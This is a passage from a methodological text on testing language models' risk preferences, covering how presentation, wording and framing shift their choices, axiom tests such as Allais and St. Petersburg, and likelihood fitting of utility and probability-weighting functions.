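Presentation affects ratings even more than it affects Opus 5's choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* had models rate how they would feel about gambling wins and losses of £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. The models rated each amount in a separate prompt, one at a time with their earlier ratings visible, or all together in one prompt. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, completed all three conditions.

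The researchers fitted a power function to the ratings. An exponent of 1 means that feeling rises in proportion to the amount, and a smaller exponent means that it rises more slowly as the amount grows.

| Condition | Gambling | Stock trading |
|---|---|---|
| Each outcome alone | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| Earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All outcomes together | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

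With an exponent of 0.2, winning £12 feels only 2.3 times as good as winning 20 pence, although it is 60 times as much money. With an exponent of 0.98, it feels 55 times as good. The second column comes from repeating the experiment with percentage changes in a share price, so the pattern does not depend on the gambling scenario.

When a model rates one amount on its own, the prompt leaves the ends of the scale undefined, and the model may give any win a high rating. When it rates all the amounts together, it can spread its ratings in proportion to the money. People's judgments also change when they compare options side by side. Neither set of ratings can simply serve as the model's utility function. Ratings made together are the more natural match for choices, because a choice always involves a comparison, but evenly spread ratings may only reflect the spacing of the amounts in the prompt.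 A tester can check for this by changing the spacing: if ten amounts run evenly from £1 to £10 in one prompt and mostly cluster near £1 in another, the rating of £5 should stay the same.

### Rephrasing the question and its probabilities

Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio experiment with two other wordings, one of them a compact list of the same figures. Gemma 4's estimated risk aversion hardly changed, but Llama 3.1 8B's was about 60 times as high with the original wording as with the compact list. For a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, the estimate from the original wording implies that Llama would give up 5.3 percentage points of return to reduce the standard deviation to 20%. The estimate from the compact list implies that it would give up less than 0.1 percentage points.

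Replacing numbers with words is a more demanding test. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, first measured what probability each of 14 expressions conveyed to a model. They offered a choice between a stated chance of $100 and, for example, a "likely" win of $100, and varied the stated chance until the model chose each option half the time. People usually take "likely" to mean about 80%. The models' figures were mostly lower and varied widely:

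| Model | "almost certain" | "likely" | "possible" | "very unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 42% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 5% | 5% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98% | 65% | 55% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 50% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 46% | 4% | 3% |

Ambiguity aversion could also lower these figures, even in a model that takes "likely" to mean 80%.

Wang and colleagues then rewrote Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen's three lists, replacing each pair of probabilities with the pair of verbal expressions that came closest to it for the model being tested. They tested five open-weight models from 2024 in four rounds, which changed the safer option, the riskier option or both, and collected 256 answers to each choice. The estimated curvature of utility stayed fairly steady in most models, but loss aversion and probability weighting often shifted. Qwen2.5 32B's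 loss aversion, for example, was 1.2 with numbers and between 1.0 and 2.0 with words. Wang and colleagues conclude that equivalent probabilities can lead to different choices depending on how the prompt expresses them.

Poor matches between words and numbers weaken this conclusion. The researchers rescaled each pair of word probabilities to add up to 100%. In Qwen2.5 32B's lists, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, but the model's own figures for these expressions, 46% and 98%, rescale to 32% and 68%. The replacements for 10% rescale to 26% in Llama 3.1 8B and 22% in Mistral 7B. The gambles in words therefore differed from those in numbers, so it was reasonable for the models' choices to differ too. Some descriptions also make little sense. For Llama, a 30% chance of one prize and a 70% chance of another became a "likely" win of the first and an "almost certain" win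 of the second, although only one of them could happen.

The matches were within about three percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, and these models' estimates also shifted. But prospect theory described the 14B model's choices poorly even when probabilities were given as numbers, and the 7B model's estimated loss aversion jumped between the lowest and highest values the fitting procedure allowed. A cleaner test would use gambles that pay a prize or nothing, describe only the chance of winning, and check that each expression keeps its measured probability when the prize is not $100.

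### Recasting gains as losses

Reframing a gamble from gains to losses differs from the other checks because a leading theory of human choice predicts that it will affect what people choose. In one version of the token gamble, the agent chooses between a sure 10 tokens and a 50% chance of 20. In the other, the agent first receives 20 tokens and must either give up 10 or face a 50% chance of losing all 20. The final amounts are identical, so an agent that cares only about those should choose the same way in both.

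Cumulative prospect theory predicts different answers to the two versions if receiving the 20 tokens moves the agent's reference point. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 and a decision weight of 0.42 for a 50% chance of either a gain or a loss, the gamble is worth a sure 7.5 tokens in the first version. In the second, the agent would give up 7.5 tokens to avoid the gamble, leaving 12.5. The agent therefore appears risk averse in the first version and risk seeking in the second. A model that answered this way would fail the stability check but would be behaving much as people do.

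*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested framing with five models that are now outdated: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario had a safe, a moderate and a risky option with the same expected value, and each model answered each version 25 times. The table shows how often the models chose the safe option, with all five combined.

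| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |

In the championship game and the two security crises, the models took more risks when the story was about losses than when it was about gains, as prospect theory predicts. In the career scenario they took more risks when the story was about gains, and in the merger and trade scenarios the framing made little difference. Translating the border dispute into French reduced the gap between the gain and loss versions from 42 percentage points to 15. When Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics, the framing effect disappeared.

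Payne concludes that models pick up framing effects from the language of a situation, but the paired stories differ in more than wording. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. The safe option in the loss version prevents the deficit from growing by half a point, but the team still loses. Even an unbiased coach who only wanted to win would take the risky option there. The results therefore don't show how the models would respond to a change of frame alone, such as the two versions of the token gamble.

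Payne's results are compatible with the idea that calculating expected value makes models' answers more stable. All three options had the same expected value, so calculating it gave a model no reason to prefer one, and the story could still influence its choice. Payne found no significant correlation between how often models attempted the calculation and how strongly the framing affected them. Gambles with equal expected values are therefore a sensitive test of framing, while gambles in which one option is clearly better might hide the effect.

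### What to do when a check fails

Averaging works best for order, where there are only two versions and neither is more correct than the other. When each choice was presented equally often in both orders, Opus 5 valued the token gamble at 9.10 and GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.50. Opus's certainty equivalents for the two orders were 0.95 apart, so if they lay equally far from 9.10, they were about 8.6 and 9.6. A tester who used only one order could have ranked Opus above or below GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the order.

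When versions of a test give different results for a reason that will also apply in use, their average may not describe any situation the model will meet. If an assistant will receive offers one at a time, the tester should rely on the version that presents them that way. The tester should also report results for gains and losses separately, since a model that is cautious with gains and takes risks with losses could look risk neutral on average.

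Testers should report each estimate with the spread of answers across prompt versions, the number of versions tested, and the results for the most extreme versions. A confidence interval from repeats of a single prompt cannot replace the spread. For Opus 5, such an interval would extend less than 0.1 tokens either way, but changing only the presentation moved the answer by 1.46 tokens. To claim that two models differ, a tester should compare them on each version and check that the difference keeps the same sign.

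Some answers do not support an estimate. A certainty equivalent requires a single switch from the gamble to the sure amount as the sure amount rises. If a model accepts 8 tokens, rejects 10 and accepts 12, a fitted curve will still produce a number, but it has no clear meaning. Mikaelson and colleagues withheld estimates in such cases, including Qwen3-8B's choice for another AI when the tokens determined how strongly that AI would be steered toward helpful behavior. The fitted shift was 4.13 tokens, the largest in that experiment, and reporting it would have made the model look extremely cautious. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend interpreting fitted parameters only after checking that the theory fits the choices and that the estimates hold when words replace numbers.

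## Testing whether a model values gambles as expected utility requires

A model can give the same answers under every wording and still value gambles in a way that doesn't fit expected utility. Discussions of "rational" or "coherent" language models often run together three claims:

- Ranking: the model's choices follow a utility ranking, so it never prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.
- Averaging: the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
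- Maximizing the expected amount: the model picks the option with the highest expected number of dollars, tokens or whatever the outcomes count.

A model that maximizes the expected amount also averages utilities, because its utility function is u(x) = x. A model that averages utilities ranks gambles consistently, because averaging gives every gamble a single value. Neither converse is true. Agent A from the earlier examples, with u(x) = √x and undistorted probabilities, averages utilities but prefers a sure 30 to a 50% chance of 100, which has an expected amount of 50. Agent B, with linear utility and w(p) = p², ranks all gambles consistently, but its values are not average utilities under any utility function.

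### A worked example

Suppose that three outcomes have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1. Under expected utility, an even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 0.5. If the agent instead follows rank-dependent utility with w(0.5) = 0.4, the gamble is worth 0.4. The same two agents value the other even gambles as follows:

| Even gamble between | Expected utility | w(0.5) = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst and best | 0.50 | 0.40 |
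| Worst and middle | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Middle and best | 0.80 | 0.76 |

A choice between the middle outcome and the first gamble cannot distinguish the two agents, because both value the gamble at less than the middle outcome's 0.6. The tester needs a sure outcome with a utility between 0.4 and 0.5. At 0.45, for example, the expected utility maximizer takes the gamble and the other agent takes the sure outcome.

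All this assumes that the tester already knows the outcomes' utilities. The test is circular if those utilities came from the probability-equivalent method. That method uses a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. It finds the chance p of the best outcome at which the agent considers the gamble as good as the middle outcome, and records p as the middle outcome's utility. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the gamble's expected utility is also p, so even an agent that heavily distorts probabilities passes.

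The test can detect violations of expected utility if the tester gets the outcomes' utilities from other choices, as the trade-off method does, or uses more gambles than the fitted utility function has parameters. In the second case, some gambles need a low outcome above zero, because a square-root utility function fits all of B's answers to gambles whose low outcome is zero. A prediction can also fail because the formula for u is wrong, so a tester should try a more flexible curve before rejecting averaging.

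### Averaging in models up to 2024

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated the outcomes' utilities mostly from choices that involved no gambles. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models pick which of two they preferred. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 in several sizes, all since superseded. For most experiments, the researchers ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 and combined the answers from both orders of the options.

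Choices between sure outcomes normally reveal only an order. Mazeika and colleagues got distances as well by using the models' inconsistency. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², following a normal distribution, so that

P(choose x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 0.5, a model that picks x 69% of the time has means 0.5 apart, and one that picks x 84% of the time has means 1 apart. The method depends on the model being less consistent when two outcomes are closer in value. A model that picks $100 over $50 every time, and $100 over $99 every time, gives no direct sign of which gap is larger. The distances then have to come from comparisons with other outcomes.

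The researchers placed gambles on the same scale by having the models compare them with other options, then measured how far each gamble's utility was from the average of its outcomes' utilities. Some gambles had stated probabilities, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. For others, the model had to estimate the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. A mismatch here could come from inconsistent beliefs about the candidates as well as from a failure to average.

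In both kinds of gamble, the mean error was smaller in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They plotted each model's error, but the only summary figure they give is a correlation of −0.676 between accuracy and error for the gambles without stated odds, which means that accuracy accounts for a little under half of the variation in error between models. On ranking, they report that preference cycles fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce.

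A falling mean error is weaker evidence of averaging than it seems, because the measure combines random error with systematic departures from averaging. In the worked example, the agent with w(0.5) = 0.4 misses by at most 0.1 if it answers without noise. An agent that averages, but whose measured utilities have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, misses by 0.16 on average, so it appears to be the worse expected utility maximizer. Larger models may have smaller errors just because they answer more consistently. Plotting the signed error against the probability of the better outcome would help separate the two kinds of error, since random errors cancel out and probability weighting leaves a curve.

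### Forced choices and option order

One objection to these results is that the models had to answer "A" or "B" even if they had no preference or would have rejected the question. Forced choice is standard in experiments on people, and the fitted model can represent indifference as an even split. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities also stayed highly correlated when the researchers changed the language, labels or phrasing, or put the question after a long stretch of programming work. These checks make it less likely that the ranking comes from a single prompt, but they don't test whether a model values a gamble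 at its expected utility, because none of them used gambles.

Another objection is that some answers depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. But it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as a sign of indifference, and note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored "B" in the same way. Averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

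Averaging should improve predictions whether or not the position bias expresses indifference, because it cancels the bias either way. A model with a position bias will also pick the same letter in both orders over a range of weak preferences. Suppose GPT-4o did this for every amount from $2,000 to $5,000. Averaging would then record it as indifferent between the car and $2,000, and between the car and $5,000, even though it surely prefers $5,000 to $2,000. No single utility for the car fits all three answers. In the averaging test, this blurs the small differences in utility that separate 0.5 from 0.4.

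Researchers still disagree about how coherent the models' values are. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues that found substantial incoherence.

### Testing the axioms one at a time

Instead of fitting utilities, a tester can check the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms directly. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, did this with several families of small open-weight models, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Models could reply "A", "B" or "Indifferent". The score for each axiom was the share of cases that satisfied it:

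| Axiom | Example | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, in both orders | The answer changes with the order, or the model cannot decide |
| Transitivity | Three moral options, compared in pairs | The three answers form a cycle |
| Continuity | A sure $20, or a p chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 | The model switches more than once |
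| Independence | $30 or $20, then a 67% chance of each with $10 otherwise | The preference reverses |

Reasoning raised compliance in every family. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without it often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and they limited most of their later analysis to reasoning models, mainly Qwen3-4B.

The higher scores are good evidence of more consistent ranking, but weak evidence of averaging. Agent B, which does not average, would pass both gambling examples in the table. In the continuity example, it switches once, between 70% and 75%. In the independence example, it prefers the gamble with $30, as would anyone who prefers more money to less, because the two gambles have the same odds and differ only in the larger prize. An independence test needs a conflict between a better prize and a better chance, as in Allais's problem. The prompts for these two axioms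 also told the model that its goal should be to maximize its monetary gain, so a high score may only show that the model follows instructions. Tak and colleagues explain that they included this instruction because they had to know how a model would order the options before they could build the mixtures.

Their separate experiment on risk gave no such goal. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B took the gamble almost whenever its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and the fitted utility and weighting curves were both close to straight lines. A model that maximizes the expected amount would show this pattern, and such a model also values gambles as expected utility requires. But every gamble paid nothing if lost, so an agent that distorts both amounts and probabilities could make the same choices. With u(x) = √x and w(p) = √p, the certainty equivalent of a p chance of x is exactly px. The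 two distortions cancel out only when the low outcome is zero. This agent would value an even gamble between 100 and 36 at about 78, although its expected value is 68. A few gambles with nonzero low outcomes would show which description fits Qwen3-4B.

### The St. Petersburg game

Caution in a single gamble is also weak evidence about whether a model averages over outcomes, as a study of the 18th-century St. Petersburg paradox illustrates. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value (a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4), so the expected value is infinite, yet people offer only small amounts to play.

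In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models, most with reasoning off, for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models made finite bids, with a median of $10. At a temperature of zero, 25 did, with a median of $20.

An agent who makes a finite bid for the game is not maximizing the expected amount of money, but may still be averaging utilities. Agent A, who averages utilities, values the game at a sure $5.83, while Agent B, who does not, values it at $3.

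The models also bid on a shorter version of the game that stopped after 20 tosses. Its expected value is $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid that amount at a temperature of 0.7, as did 25 at a temperature of zero. The short game never pays more than the full one and occasionally pays less, because it removes the largest prizes. For A, the short game is worth about a cent less. Yet the median bid for the full game was $10, so at least 11 models must have bid more for the short game than for the full one. This violates stochastic dominance, so neither expected utility nor rank-dependent utility can explain it, whatever the shapes of u and w.

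Huang and colleagues conclude that the models' humanlike caution in the full game does not come from a humanlike way of weighing risks. They did not run the same prompts on people, so their comparison relies on earlier human studies. A simple explanation for the reversal is that calculating the expected value gives a usable answer in the short game but not in the full one, where the models give a small, conventional number instead.

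Bids also depended on the budget stated in the prompt. When the budget was $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 models offered nearly all of it. An expected utility maximizer with logarithmic utility of wealth would pay about $8 with a budget of $100 and $14 with a budget of $10,000. Bidding everything is consistent with maximizing the expected amount of money, but most of those 13 models had failed to do that when the prompt mentioned no budget.

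### When the model has to supply the probabilities

When the odds are not stated, subjective expected utility uses the agent's own beliefs as the probabilities in the averaging rule. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely an agent's choices follow this standard with a parameter α, which replaces 1/τ in the logit rule. Each option's value is its subjective expected utility, on a scale from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows its choices approach perfect maximization. Between options worth 0.5 and 0.4, an agent with α = 10 picks the better one 73% of the time, and one with α = 50 does so more than 99% of the time.

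Helzner fits beliefs, utilities and α together from the choices. In simulations with realistic amounts of data, the method recovered α well but could barely separate beliefs from utilities, because an option's value multiplies the two. For example, a 50% chance of an outcome with a utility of 0.6 contributes 0.3, and so does a 60% chance of an outcome with a utility of 0.5. Adding gambles with stated probabilities separates beliefs from utilities in principle, but with the total number of choices held fixed, it narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by less than 1%.

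Helzner then applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on insurance-claims triage and bets on urns, at several temperatures. Varying the temperature is a way to check the method, because raising it should make choices less sensitive to value. The estimates of α differed systematically with temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task and were inconclusive in the other two.

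The parameter α measures conformity to averaging only if averaging is the right description. Without noise, Agent B would always take a sure 40 over a 50% chance of 100. If the tester assumes linear utility, each of these choices counts as a mistake and lowers α, even though B chooses consistently. A low α can therefore mean either that the choices are noisy or that they precisely follow a different rule. Helzner compares values of α only within one experimental design, since the estimate also depends on the design's outcomes and options.

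Andrews recommends a test that needs no formula for beliefs or utility. The model divides a budget between claims that pay out in different states of the world, at several sets of prices. Suppose a claim that pays $1 if it rains costs twice as much as one that pays $1 if it stays dry, and the model buys more rain claims. If it is risk averse or risk neutral, it must consider rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. If the prices are then swapped and it buys more dry claims, it must consider dry weather at least twice as likely as rain, and no set of beliefs allows both. A theorem by Echenique and Saito gives the complete list of such contradictions for any finite set of choices, so a model that passes the test has some belief and some concave utility function that fit all its answers. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had run this test on a language model.

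Tak and colleagues offered models a prize for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls or from one with an unknown mix of the two. Most models nearly always chose the known urn. Ambiguity aversion could explain this choice, but so could expected utility maximization with a belief that the unknown urn is mostly black. To tell them apart, the tester also has to offer the prize for a black ball. An expected utility maximizer can't strictly prefer the known urn both times, because it would have to believe that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

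### How noise can produce or hide an Allais pattern

The common-ratio version of Allais's problem has two choices. In the first, the agent chooses between a sure amount x and an 80% chance of 100. The second divides both probabilities by four, so the agent chooses between a 25% chance of x and a 20% chance of 100. Expected utility requires the same preference in both, but many people take the sure amount in the first choice and the 20% chance of 100 in the second.

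*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) examines the effect of noise in choices. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in value by four. If the noise is the same size in both choices, as in the logit rule, the answers then move toward an even split. The table shows this effect at τ = 5 for two agents with linear utility. One maximizes expected value, and the other uses Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function with γ = 0.61.

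| Agent | x | Takes a sure x over an 80% chance of 100 | Takes a 25% chance of x over a 20% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 90 | 88% | 62% |
| Inverse-S weighting | 50 | 10% | 9% |
| Inverse-S weighting | 75 | 95% | 30% |

The expected-value maximizer seems to move toward the riskier option, although its preferences never change. If its two answers are independent, it gives the Allais pair 33% of the time and the opposite pair only 7% of the time, an imbalance that is easy to mistake for a systematic violation. The agent with distorted probabilities does violate expected utility, but the violation can't be seen at x = 50 because its two percentages are nearly the same.

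Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend a stricter criterion, which counts a violation only if the majority choice reverses. Only the last row of the table counts as a violation under this criterion. They show that it does not wrongly reject expected utility under a wide range of assumptions about noise. Comparing the raw percentages is safe if the randomness is in the utility function, since the same random utility then applies before and after the division. It is not safe if the randomness is added to each option's value, as it is in the logit rule for language models.

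In a survey of 143 experiments by Blavatskyy and colleagues, 78% were consistent with the common-ratio effect. Under the stricter majority criterion, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the effect in only 41% and its reverse in 7%. McGranaghan and colleagues used a wider range of amounts and probabilities and reported no systematic effect. Their data meet the majority criterion for the effect in 10% of cases and for its reverse in another 10%. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. For the agent with inverse-S weighting, for example, the majority choice reverses only if x is between about 61 and 90.

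With a language model, a tester can search for that range by varying x. Under expected utility, the amount at which the model chooses each option half the time should be the same in both choices, and symmetric noise does not move it. Averaging stated prices is less reliable because noise can produce a difference that looks like a common-ratio effect. For example, Agent A values an 80% chance of 100 at 64. If its utility for each option is off by 0.5 in either direction with equal probability, the amounts it names average 64.25 for the first choice but 68 for the second, because the same error in utility shifts the amount more when the probabilities are small.

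Allais's original pairs differ only in the outcome of an 89% chance that both options share. The difference in expected utility between the options is therefore 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5) in both pairs, which has the advantage that noise of a constant size affects both pairs equally. An expected utility maximizer with such noise would choose the safer option equally often in each pair, and would be as likely to choose it only in the first pair as only in the second.

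### What rank-dependent utility rules out

Rank-dependent utility allows both Allais patterns, because changing the probabilities or the shared outcome can change the decision weights. It does not require them. Agent B never shows the common-ratio effect, since squaring probabilities preserves their ratios. The theory does forbid four things:

- Preference cycles.
- Violations of stochastic dominance, such as paying more for the 20-toss game than for the full one.
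- A change in value when the prompt splits one outcome into two identical parts. "A 25% chance of 20, another 25% chance of 20, otherwise nothing" must be worth the same as "a 50% chance of 20, otherwise nothing".
- A change in preference when a shared outcome changes but keeps its probability and its rank.

Splitting outcomes is the easiest of these to test. An agent with linear utility that applied Tversky and Kahneman's curve to each stated probability separately would value the split version of the gamble at 11.6 and the ordinary version at 8.4.

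Of these rules, the one about shared outcomes most directly distinguishes rank-dependent utility from a general sensitivity to context. The example below uses two gambles with three equally likely outcomes, one of which they share. The values are those of agent B, which gives the best, middle and worst outcomes weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9.

| Shared outcome | 100, 40 and the shared outcome | 70, 52 and the shared outcome | B's choice |
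|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.0 | 30.7 | Second gamble |
| 30 | 41.1 | 41.8 | Second gamble |
| 200 | 77.8 | 74.4 | First gamble |

When the shared outcome rises from 10 to 30, it is still the worst outcome in both gambles, so its weight stays the same and its contribution cancels out. At 200 it becomes the best outcome, the others move down a rank, and B's preference reverses. An expected utility maximizer's preference would never reverse, because the shared outcome cancels out in all three rows.

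A tester running this on a model should repeat each row many times, showing the two gambles in both orders to balance position bias. If the model follows rank-dependent utility with constant noise, it should choose the first gamble equally often when the shared outcome is 10 and when it is 30, because the difference in value between the gambles is the same. With 400 replies per row, a gap of more than about 7 percentage points between those rows would be hard to attribute to chance. If the model's answers shift as much between 10 and 30 as between 30 and 200, it is reacting to something other than rank, and a weighting function fitted to its choices would not describe how it makes them.

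## Fitting the two functions to the choices

A researcher fits a theory to a model's choices by searching for the parameter values that make those choices most probable. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded choices as a function of the parameters.

### The likelihood

Take a set of questions that each offer a gamble or a sure amount, with no losses. In question i, the gamble pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ and a smaller amount yᵢ otherwise, and the sure amount is sᵢ. With power utility and Prelec's weighting function, the rank-dependent value of the gamble is

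Gᵢ = w(pᵢ)xᵢ^a + [1 − w(pᵢ)]yᵢ^a, where w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

The logit rule turns the difference between this value and the utility of the sure amount into a probability of taking the gamble:

Pᵢ = 1 / [1 + exp(−(Gᵢ − sᵢ^a)/τ)].

If the model takes the gamble in kᵢ of its nᵢ replies to question i, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

ln L = Σᵢ [kᵢ ln Pᵢ + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)].

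A program then finds the values of four parameters that maximize this sum: the utility exponent a, the curvature α and height β of the weighting function, and the noise scale τ. Questions with losses require a fifth parameter, loss aversion λ. Many language models favor the option in one position, so it is also worth adding a constant to the exponent of the logit rule when the gamble comes first and subtracting it when the gamble comes second. Buchanan and Foster include a similar term when they fit the choices of commercial models.

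The sum treats every reply as independent. This is reasonable when each repeat of a prompt is run in a separate conversation, but a model that sees its earlier choices may copy them.

### Parameters that stand in for one another

Different parameter values can predict almost the same choices. Suppose that a researcher offers only a 50% chance of 20 tokens against various sure amounts. All three rows below put the certainty equivalent at 9.5:

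| a | w(0.5) | τ | Takes the gamble over a sure 8 | Takes the gamble over a sure 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.475 | 1.00 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.551 | 0.51 | 82% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.640 | 0.24 | 83% | 19% |

With 50 replies per sure amount, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the data could not distinguish these rows. The first row describes a slight pessimist with linear utility, and the last describes an optimist with sharply curved utility. Separating them requires a wider range of gambles, including some whose low outcome is above zero.

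The noise parameter τ falls by three quarters from the first row to the last, although the agent is equally consistent in all three. This happens because τ is in units of utility, and a lower exponent shrinks every difference in utility, so fitted values of τ are comparable only if the exponents are the same. One remedy is to replace Gᵢ − sᵢ^a in the logit rule with cᵢ − sᵢ, where cᵢ is the gamble's certainty equivalent under the fitted functions. τ is then in tokens or dollars and equals 1 in all three rows.

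The choice between the two versions can also affect the estimated risk attitude. Agents A and B from the earlier examples have the same certainty equivalent for every gamble that pays either a prize or nothing, yet a program that uses the utility version will return separate estimates of a and β from such gambles. It can do so because constant noise in utility produces different noise in money for the two agents. The noise in money is the same at every stake for B, whose utility is linear, but for A, whose utility is a square root, it doubles when the certainty equivalent rises from 25 to 100. The program therefore infers the shape of utility from the pattern of errors, and this inference depends entirely on the assumed noise rule.

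The utility version also fits very cautious agents poorly. When an agent with a = 1 chooses between a sure 11 and an even chance of 20 or 5, with undistorted probabilities and τ fixed at 1, it takes the sure amount 18% of the time. Lowering a to 0.5 raises this to 49%, but no positive exponent raises it above about 50.4%, because the utilities converge as a approaches zero. A model that always took the sure 11 could not be fitted without a smaller τ. Buchanan and Foster cite Apesteguia and Ballester's general proof of this problem and choose a utility formula that avoids it.

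### Intervals

A fitted value needs an interval that shows which other values are consistent with the choices. Most programs calculate a standard error from how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak, which works well when there are many replies and the peak is roughly symmetrical. A profile interval is safer when there are few replies or the peak is lopsided. The researcher fixes *a* at each of a range of trial values, refits the other parameters each time, and records the best log-likelihood. The 95% interval contains every value of *a* whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. If other parameters can compensate for a change in *a*, as in the table, the interval is wide because the choices are consistent with many values of *a*.

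The third method is the bootstrap, which refits the theory to many artificial data sets and takes the middle 95% of the estimates. A parametric bootstrap draws those data sets from the fitted theory, so it shows how much the estimates would vary if the theory were true. Resampling whole questions, or whole wordings of the prompt, also captures some of the variation from questions the theory fits badly. This is usually better for a language model, because thousands of repeats can make the sampling error tiny without reducing the differences between wordings.

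### A model that never wavers

Several frontier models answer the token questions the same way every time. Suppose a model takes the 50% chance of 20 over a sure 9 in all 50 replies, and takes a sure 10 over the same gamble in all 50. With undistorted probabilities, the first choice requires 0.5 × 20^a > 9^a, so a must exceed ln 0.5 / ln 0.45, or about 0.87. The second requires 0.5 × 20^a < 10^a, so a must be below 1. Every exponent between those limits can reproduce all 100 replies.

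The likelihood then has no peak. With a at 0.93, it keeps rising as the noise shrinks:

| τ | Takes the gamble over a sure 9 | Takes a sure 10 over the gamble | Log-likelihood of the 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 69% | −37.3 |
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 98.3% | −1.9 |
| 0.05 | 99.96% | 99.97% | −0.04 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The program lowers τ until it reaches the bound the researcher set, and returns an exponent that depends on where the search began. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) describes the same behavior in fits to people's choices in a cooperation game, where the logit rule reaches a perfect fit by becoming deterministic.

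Exact ties are an exception, because the logit rule gives each tied option a probability of one half however small τ is. An exponent of 1 makes the gamble and the sure 10 equal in value, so the 50 replies to that question have a log-likelihood of −34.7. The fit therefore appears to reject risk neutrality decisively, even though a model that maximizes expected value and takes the sure amount in a tie would give exactly these answers. A researcher can avoid this by offering 9.9 and 10.1 instead of 10. A model that prefers the gamble to 9.9 and prefers 10.1 to the gamble has an exponent between 0.986 and 1.015.

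When the fitted choice probabilities are all 0% or 100%, a parametric bootstrap makes the estimated exponent look more precise than it is. Every simulated data set is identical to the original, so a search that starts from the same point returns the same exponent each time. The bootstrap interval then has zero width, even though the data are consistent with any exponent from 0.87 to 1. A profile interval covers this whole range.

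In such a case the researcher should report the range rather than a single value:

- The certainty equivalent lies between 9 and 10.
- If the model does not distort probabilities, a lies between 0.87 and 1, with 1 possible if ties go to the sure amount. If w(0.5) is free, these answers set no limit on a.
- The noise has only an upper limit. No reversals in 50 replies means, with 95% confidence, that the model reverses less than about 6% of the time, which puts τ below about 0.14 when a is 0.93.

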